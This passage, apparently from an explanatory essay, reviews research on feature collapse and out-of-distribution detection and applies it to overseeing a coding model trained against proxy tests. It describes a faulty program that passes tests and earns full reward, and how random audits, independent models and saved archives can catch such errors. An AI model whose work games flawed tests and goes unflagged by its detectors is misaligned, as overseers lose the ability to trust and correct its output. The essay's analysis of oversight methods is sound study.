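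In one version of this problem, called feature collapse, a network gives an unfamiliar input the same representation as familiar ones. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, study systems that become less confident as an input's representation gets further from those of the training data. Feature collapse makes such a system fail. As *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains, the familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally far from the centre of every class, so they get the same score. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that collapse makes it impossible to detect unfamiliar inputs from high-level representations.

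One remedy is to require the representation to roughly preserve distances between inputs:

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖,

where a and b are positive constants. The left side prevents different inputs from sharing a representation, and the right side prevents small changes in the input from having huge effects. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained networks on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested whether they could tell these from pictures of house numbers. One type of detector scored 0.498 without the constraint, where guessing scores 0.5, and 0.959 with it. The networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole gain. A second type of detector scored 0.876 without the constraint, so collapse was not always so severe.

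*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) also finds that distance constraints reduce collapse, whereas training a network to reconstruct its input doesn't prevent it. But these constraints guarantee little separation between nearly identical inputs, so the faulty list program and a correct one could still have very similar representations.

Narrow training data make collapse more likely. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, consider a classifier trained on a single kind of image, such as slides of colon tissue. Features that mark an image as a tissue slide don't help tell one tissue from another, so a minimal sufficient representation contains no information about them. Real networks compress less, and the paper's experiments don't show that the information falls to zero. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) adds that varied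 image collections largely avoid the problem because their classes come from many visual settings. Varied training text may protect language models in a similar way.

Even without complete collapse, uncertainty can be a poor guide. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise cats, aeroplanes and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector based on the network's features scored 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats. A detector based on confidence has a different weakness, because it measures how strongly the model favours one known label over the others, not whether any of them applies. For a language model trained to judge how two sentences are related, such detectors classed more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets as familiar.

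Larger models did better, but improvement with size was slow. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest network they tried, it ranked more than 5% of pairs wrongly on a difficult collection. They treat this as a limit on any detector that uses those features, although a nonlinear one might do better. Gathering more familiar data doesn't help either. Methods that measure disagreement among plausible models become more confident as such data accumulate, even about inputs unlike anything in the data.

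A distinguishing input can look familiar. The faulty list program may have appeared many times in training and earned the full reward each time. In that case, even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag it.

### What breaks the loop

Overseers can find such errors by checking outcomes without relying on the model. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, the model's forecasts do not help identify the 10% of passing programs that are wrong. But if the overseers pick passing programs at random and examine them thoroughly, 44 checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one wrong program. If only one passing program in a thousand is wrong, they need about 4,600 checks for the same chance.

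Bug reports and failures in use can also reveal errors that the tests missed, even if nobody predicted them. But they come late, and users report only the faults they notice, so a wrong number that looks plausible may never be reported.

A second model can help if its representation preserves a distinction that the first model lost. Yang and colleagues set a detector to accept 95% of familiar colon images. When the detector used the colon classifier's own representation, it also accepted 61.2% of images from other domains. Adding a filter based on DINOv2, an image model trained on a broad collection of pictures, reduced this to 0.7%. The filter did not help with unfamiliar kinds of colon tissue, and about 40% of those images were still accepted.

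The source of the second model's knowledge matters more than whether it was trained separately. The two independently trained networks in the Waterbirds experiment both tended to rely on the background. Further training can also remove the advantage of a broad model. Across ten datasets, a detector that used DINOv2 without further training missed an average of 0.9% of images from other domains. After Yang and colleagues trained DINOv2 to classify each narrow dataset, a similar detector missed an average of 25.4%. An overseer who wants an independent check on a coding model therefore has a reason to keep a copy from before the proxy training, or to use a model trained with different tests.

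Developers can correct an error long after it happened if they saved each program and its task description. Once someone discovers the problem with negative numbers, the developers can run new tests on the old programs and retrain the model on the corrected results. If they saved only the test results or the model's activations, the data processing inequality implies that they can't recover information that is missing from those records.

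Even a complete archive contains only what someone recorded. If the logs omitted the CUDA installation, developers can change the logging so that future runs show whether it failed, but if no other trace of the old runs exists, nobody can tell in which of them the installation failed.
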